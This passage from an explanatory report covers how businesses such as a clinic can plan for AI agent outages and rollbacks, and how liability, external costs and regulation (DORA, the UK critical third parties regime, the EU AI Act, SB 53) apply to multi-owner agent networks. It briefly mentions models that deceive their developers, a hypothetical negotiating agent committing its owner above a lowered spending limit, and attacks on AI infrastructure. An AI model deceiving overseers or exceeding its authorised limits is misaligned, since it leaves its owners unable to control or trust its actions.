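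A record of sources would also help the clinic later. If each booking listed the notes the agent had relied on, staff could find the 40 affected patients without discarding everyone else's appointments.

Restoring an old copy can also cause harm. If the booking agent paid a supplier on Tuesday and the clinic restores Monday's copy, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns of this and of restored agents reusing permissions they had already used up. The clinic needs to keep a list of completed outside actions in a place that a rollback doesn't affect, and the agent's software must check the list before acting. Staff should also restart the agent's session, because repairing a database doesn't remove bad information from the text a model is working with (*Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, 2026).

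Research on recovery is thin. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### How much downtime to plan for

Providers' status pages give a rough idea of how often a clinic would need a fallback. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its API, the connection that customers' programs use, had been available for 99.17% of the previous 90 days, or about 18 hours of downtime. By 26 August, the 90-day figure was 99.46%, or just under 12 hours of downtime. At that rate, a clinic would be without the API for about 47 hours a year.

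OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, equivalent to 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days, and 99.91% for ChatGPT. These figures cover an earlier period and predate OpenAI's July outages, so they don't show that OpenAI is the safer choice. They are also averages across models, customer tiers and types of error, and OpenAI warns that an individual customer's experience may differ.

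### Four kinds of fallback

The clinic can switch to another provider, run a smaller model on its own computer, offer a reduced service, or do the work by hand. Each option needs preparation:

| Fallback | Spare capacity | What to test | What staff practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Reserved capacity for the busiest hour | Instructions and tools on the other model, after every update | Switching over and back |
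| Smaller local model | A computer fast enough for the busiest hour | Which tasks the model does well enough | Starting it and checking its answers |
| Reduced service | Enough for urgent requests | Whether urgent requests still get through | Deciding which work can wait |
| Manual work | Staff and telephone lines | Access to records while the AI systems are down | Doing the whole task without AI |

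A second AI provider can keep nearly the full service going if it doesn't share the fault that stopped the main one. A local model keeps a clinic's patient data in the building and can work without the internet, but it will probably make more mistakes, so the clinic might let it fill in forms and leave decisions to staff. Manual work depends least on technology but is the slowest option.

Combining the options often makes more sense than choosing one. Suppose the clinic receives 60 requests an hour and each takes a staff member six minutes. Handling them all without the agent would take six people. Two people can handle 20 an hour, which is enough if 15 are urgent and the others can wait. After a four-hour outage, 160 requests are waiting. If the agent can then process 100 an hour while 60 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog takes another four hours, so waits are longer than usual for eight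 hours in total.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise industrial operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before staff return to a system without AI. They also recommend keeping a known good state to restore and including ways to bypass or replace the AI in emergency plans. They want staff to practise checking the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The agencies add that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. The guidance is voluntary and written for industrial sites, but a threshold agreed beforehand would help in a clinic as well as a water plant, because people are often slow to abandon a system that still partly works.

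The clinic can test its preparations by switching off the booking agent without warning on a quiet morning, with a supervisor ready to turn it back on. The clinic should measure how long staff take to notice and how many requests they complete in an hour. The drill may also reveal that the password for the backup is stored in the system that is down. Regular drills would help prevent the loss of skill that colonoscopy researchers have looked for, although one morning a quarter is probably too little practice for difficult work.

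### When everybody switches at once

A drill at one clinic can't show whether the backup provider could handle the load in a real outage, when thousands of other customers would need it too. If the main provider handles 600 requests a second and the backup has spare capacity for only 50, the backup will overload if more than about 8% of the main provider's traffic moves to it.

Reserved capacity protects the clinic if the provider keeps it free, but unused capacity costs money. Customers can also reduce the surge by moving only urgent requests at first and waiting a random few minutes before moving the rest. Switching back needs the same care, because a recently recovered provider may fail again if all its customers return in the same minute.

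### A day of partial recovery

Anthropic's outages on 13 November 2026 show that parts of a service can recover at different times. Anthropic's status log marks the login failure as resolved at 11:58 UTC (Anthropic, 2026). At 13:09, Anthropic reported a new problem with Claude's website, its coding tool and the API. By 14:36 the website and API were recovering, but the connectors that link Claude to other services and the agents that Anthropic runs for customers were still unreliable. At 15:33 errors on the main services were back to normal, but scheduled tasks were running more than two hours late and some had not run at all. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved five minutes later.

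A clinic that tests only whether Claude answers could declare an outage over too soon, because scheduled tasks may have been missed or delayed. If its agent sends appointment reminders every morning, a skipped run may leave patients without reminders and produce no error message. A late run may remind patients whom staff have already phoned. The clinic needs its own list of the tasks due that day, stored outside the AI service, so that staff can check which ones ran and cancel any they have already done by hand.

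At the same time, a separate fault at Microsoft caused many requests to fail for customers who used Claude with Microsoft's mail and calendar. The fault lasted more than 24 hours, from the afternoon of 12 November until 16:40 the next day. Switching to another AI model would probably not have helped, because the new model would have needed the same mailbox. The useful fallback for that work was a recent copy of the calendar and somebody who could use it.

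## Who is responsible when the network has no single owner

When a clinic pays for fallbacks, drills and monitoring, it also protects people with no connection to it. If its booking agent stops spreading wrong dates, the transport firm makes fewer wasted journeys and other clinics' patients get to hospital. They don't pay the clinic for this, so it has little financial reason to consider them when it sets its security budget.

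### Why the clinic buys too little protection

Suppose failures that start at the clinic cause $40,000 of harm a year. The clinic bears $10,000 of this, and the other $30,000 falls on patients, partner firms and strangers. Each safeguard costs $3,000 a year and halves whatever harm remains:

| Safeguard | Total harm avoided | Part that the clinic saves | Cost to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
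| Second | $10,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Third | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,000 |
| Fourth | $2,500 | $625 | $3,000 |

The clinic buys only the first safeguard, although the second and third would also prevent more harm than they cost. Skipping those two saves the clinic $2,250 a year and leaves everyone else $11,250 worse off. Economists call harm that falls on others an external cost. If the clinic had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would buy three safeguards without anyone telling it to.

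Some failures profit the firm whose agent causes them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that began to set prices by algorithm. Where two or three stations competed, their margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Drivers paid for the failure, so the stations had no reason to look for it. The programs were not language models, but firms using language models would have the same incentive.

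Insecure partners can also make a firm's own protection less worthwhile. Suppose a leak of all its patient records would cost a clinic $100,000. Each year there is a 10% chance that the leak starts in the clinic's own systems, and a separate 10% chance that it starts at each of six insecure partners. A safeguard for the clinic's systems costs $9,000 a year. If all six partners are secure, the safeguard saves the clinic $10,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If none of them is secure, it saves only about $5,300 a year, because the records will often leak anyway.

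If all seven firms face the same costs and risks, they may all go without the safeguard because each expects the others to. All seven would be better off under a rule requiring them to buy it. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Kunreuther and Heal analysed this problem for airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but also carry bags transferred from other airlines.

### What contracts can't reach

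The clinic could try to solve the problem by contract, for example by agreeing to pay the transport firm for every car it books by mistake. That would give the clinic a reason to prevent the firm's losses, but it wouldn't help the man across town who missed his hospital visit because the patient had taken the last car. He isn't a party to the contract, and neither the clinic nor the firm has a reason to add a clause that would make it pay him.

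More contracts between the owners would not help him. Even if all 21 pairs of the seven owners in the clinic's network signed contracts, he would not be a party to any of them. He might be able to sue without a contract, but he would first have to discover that he lost the car because of a misread date, and the evidence is in the records of at least three companies.

Contracts also fail to cover some losses that one signing firm causes another. Standard terms for online services usually cap what the supplier must pay, often at about a year's fees. If the clinic pays an AI provider $6,000 a year and an outage costs the clinic $50,000, the provider would pay at most 12% of the loss under such a cap. The provider then has only a weak incentive to protect the clinic, as the clinic does to protect strangers.

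### One owner, several owners or none

Reid and colleagues sort networks of agents by the strongest set of rules that all the agents' owners share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. The clinic's booking, filing and accounts agents are an example. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they write together or a platform sets for them. The clinic, the pharmacy and the insurer would be under federated governance if they all joined a booking exchange with binding terms. In an open environment, agents meet without shared rules, as when an unknown patient's assistant contacts the clinic through its website.

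An organisation can misjudge its own tier. The clinic may have built its website agent to talk to people and tested it only with people. Once patients send their own assistants, the network includes agents that the clinic doesn't govern and may not be able to distinguish from human visitors.

Reid and colleagues single out four practices that come under strain: attribution (working out who caused an outcome), authorisation (making sure that an agent has permission to act), oversight (letting people follow what agents do and step in) and evaluation (checking that the system is fit for its purpose). They are already harder with several agents than with one. When the agents belong to different organisations, each practice also needs something that no single owner can provide:

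| Practice | What goes wrong between organisations | Controls that Reid and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each owner has part of the record, and the parts don't fit together | Identities that everyone can check, and logs that each owner signs |
| Authorisation | An agent commits its owner to something the owner can't undo | Both agents confirm the terms, and the deal takes effect after a delay |
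| Oversight | Each owner sees only its own agents | Shared incident reports and monitoring of the whole group |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test the other owners' agents | Compulsory joint tests in a shared environment |

One example of the authorisation problem is a company whose agent negotiates for server equipment over several days. The company authorises $20,000 by mistake, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the talks. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the buyer and seller belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the seller is a separate party with a deal, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

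In an open environment, nobody can require any of these controls. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow set of tasks, or give it more freedom but rely on voluntary standards for checking other agents' identities. These checks matter because one person can run many agents that vouch for one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each.

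Technical standards for digital identities already exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates that secure their connections until the Let's Encrypt service began issuing them free and automatically. There is also nobody with the power to halt a failure spreading across several companies' platforms, and an operator that tried might be liable for the interruption.

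Reid and colleagues do not recommend laws, but they conclude that some of these are gaps that no single organisation, and perhaps no voluntary group, can close. They add that some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive, so a victim has nobody to hold responsible. Making each firm pay for the harm it causes would not work in those cases, even with perfect records.

### Rules in force

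These are the main measures that bear on the problem as of December 2026:

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks of them | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms, and technology suppliers that regulators name as critical | Firms must manage technology risks, report major incidents and put certain terms in supplier contracts; named suppliers must accept direct oversight | January 2025; first suppliers named in November 2025 |
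| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury names | Manage risks to their critical services, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents | Rules from January 2025; first suppliers named in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | Test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
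| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties for the largest companies | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; the largest must also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The largest developers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Agent standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Anyone who chooses to use them | Follow common methods for agents' security, identity and communication | Work began in 2026 |
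| White House accord | Six technology companies | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | September 2026; not enforceable |

NIST's work addresses the identity problem most directly. But a common standard only specifies how an agent should prove its identity, and somebody would still have to issue and cancel identities.

### Finance has gone furthest

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, and the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) used these registers to find the suppliers that matter most. They considered how much of the financial system relies on a supplier, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. The registers give European regulators a partial map of who depends on whom in finance. The map includes contracts but not the messages between firms' systems, so it could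 show that 500 banks rent from one company but not that one bank's agent sends bad data to another's.

The regulators named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* explains that the regulators can inspect a named supplier and require it to fix problems. If serious problems persist, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with it. That threat is hard to carry out against a supplier that nobody can replace, because cutting it off would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

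None of the 19 is a specialist AI company. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future but gave no date, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, published on 2 December 2026. For now, the supervisors' demands reach AI companies through their customers. In July 2026 the supervisors set out how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement puts no new legal duties on AI developers, but banks must already include terms on audits, incident notices, recovery and exit in their technology contracts. An AI company that wants a bank as a customer will therefore have to accept those terms.

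Britain's regime covers fewer suppliers. It began on 13 July 2026 with Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Regulators oversee only the services that finance depends on, and banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

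The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that named suppliers must communicate openly and promptly with their customers during major incidents. Such a rule could have helped customers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September.

Britain has not designated a specialist AI company as a critical third party either, though the case for doing so is growing. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for critical AI and cloud providers to come under the regime. After the first four designations,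 the committee said that specific AI firms might need to follow, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

The AI models that banks can rent through Amazon, Google and Microsoft may already be partly covered, depending on whether regulators treat them as part of the critical service. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't get this protection.

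### Laws that wait for a catastrophe

The EU AI Act and the state laws bind AI developers directly, but they were written for different failures. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that ends within hours would not meet the infrastructure criterion, because it is not irreversible.

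California's law has a similar gap. The critical safety incidents it defines include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The outages of 3 September would not count. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would count only if it fitted the narrower category of models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

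If the September outages had stopped a critical service at a European bank, the bank might have had to report it under DORA. The regulator would then have learned about the failure from the bank, a customer, while the companies that knew the cause had no matching duty to report. A clinic's patients would have had even less protection, because DORA covers only finance. Hospitals, cloud companies and data centres in the EU have cybersecurity duties under the NIS2 directive, but it does not regulate how their agents deal with each other.

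### Learning from other firms' failures

Reporting an incident also helps other organisations. If the insurer announced that its agent had misread a date, hundreds of other firms could check their own agents for the same mistake, but only the insurer would be embarrassed. Reid and colleagues find that public databases mostly record dramatic failures that were already known, while organisations keep the subtler ones to themselves. The subtler failures are often the most useful to others, because they show what is about to go wrong elsewhere.

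DORA requires financial firms to report major ICT-related incidents. According to National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*, firms reported 3,383 in 2025, or about one for every five or six firms. Around a third affected more than one country. The main causes were system failures and events outside the firm, including failures at suppliers. Only 10% were related to cybersecurity, so a law that covered just attacks would have missed roughly nine in ten. The regulators publish the figures without naming firms, which removes much of the embarrassment of reporting. But a clinic can't learn from totals which setting to change, so a useful reporting system for AI agents would also have to describe individual failures.

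### Voluntary help

The US government has mostly left AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press sets out its terms in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An outside auditor could find weaknesses a company has missed, but nobody can enforce the accord. It also covers only what happens inside each company, while the harm described here often arises between companies.

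Nine days later, Anthropic announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for systems such as power grids and water supplies. The company is offering Claude models, its engineers and its latest research to firms that supply operators with security, manufacturing and technology, according to the announcement, which AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) quotes.

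This could help a small water company more than a law would, because a law can require the company to fix a weakness but can't supply an engineer who knows how. However, Anthropic decides who gets help and can end the programme at any time. The programme could also make many operators depend on the same AI supplier. A water company that uses Claude to defend its pumps would also need a defence that works when Claude is down.

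### What binding duties would cost

The argument for binding duties is strongest where people outside the firms bear most of the harm and firms hold back on security because their partners do. Voluntary programmes do little about either problem, since the firms with the least to gain from protection are the least likely to join. But laws also have drawbacks, and a poorly targeted one could make a network less secure.

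Compliance burdens small firms most. If audits and reports cost a supplier $300,000 a year, that is 15% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 million, but 0.0015% for one with sales of $20 billion. Contract terms can also put small firms at a disadvantage. A large AI company can employ lawyers to negotiate with every bank, while a start-up may give up on selling to banks.

Rules can entrench the largest suppliers and make common-cause failures more likely. AFP reports that powerful figures in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of encouraging regulation to protect themselves from smaller rivals. The two companies may also sincerely believe that the risks are serious, and a rule can be sound even if its supporters profit from it. Andries told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the DORA regime. They may be ready for oversight, or they may expect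 banks to treat being listed as an endorsement. The FCA stresses that naming a supplier does not authorise it, but a cautious bank might still prefer a supplier that regulators already inspect.

A firm can also comply without becoming safer. An auditor can confirm that the clinic has a written plan for outages, but not that the receptionist can book a patient without the agent. DORA partly avoids this by requiring some firms and suppliers to take part in tests where specialists imitate real attackers. Reuters reports that a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and that a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours in November. Both companies had been on the list for about a year. Being on the list didn't prevent these outages, but they don't show that oversight has failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

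Duties to report incidents and disclose dependencies are easier to justify than duties to use a particular technical defence. They are fairly cheap to comply with, mostly benefit people outside the organisation that complies, and stay useful when attackers change their methods. Stricter duties, such as regularly testing fallbacks, make most sense for suppliers that many people can't do without.

Size is a poor way to identify those suppliers. The AI Act's test is based on the computing power used in training, and California's strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither test would have identified the widely used LiteLLM library before attackers used it to steal credentials. Oversight under DORA and the British regime depends instead on how much harm a supplier's failure would do, which is how Form3, a payments company far smaller than Amazon, came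 under the same oversight.

To apply that test outside finance, regulators would need registers from hospitals, transport firms and many others. A clinic could probably list its own suppliers in a day, but the companies it pays would also have to disclose whose data centres, models and login systems they use.
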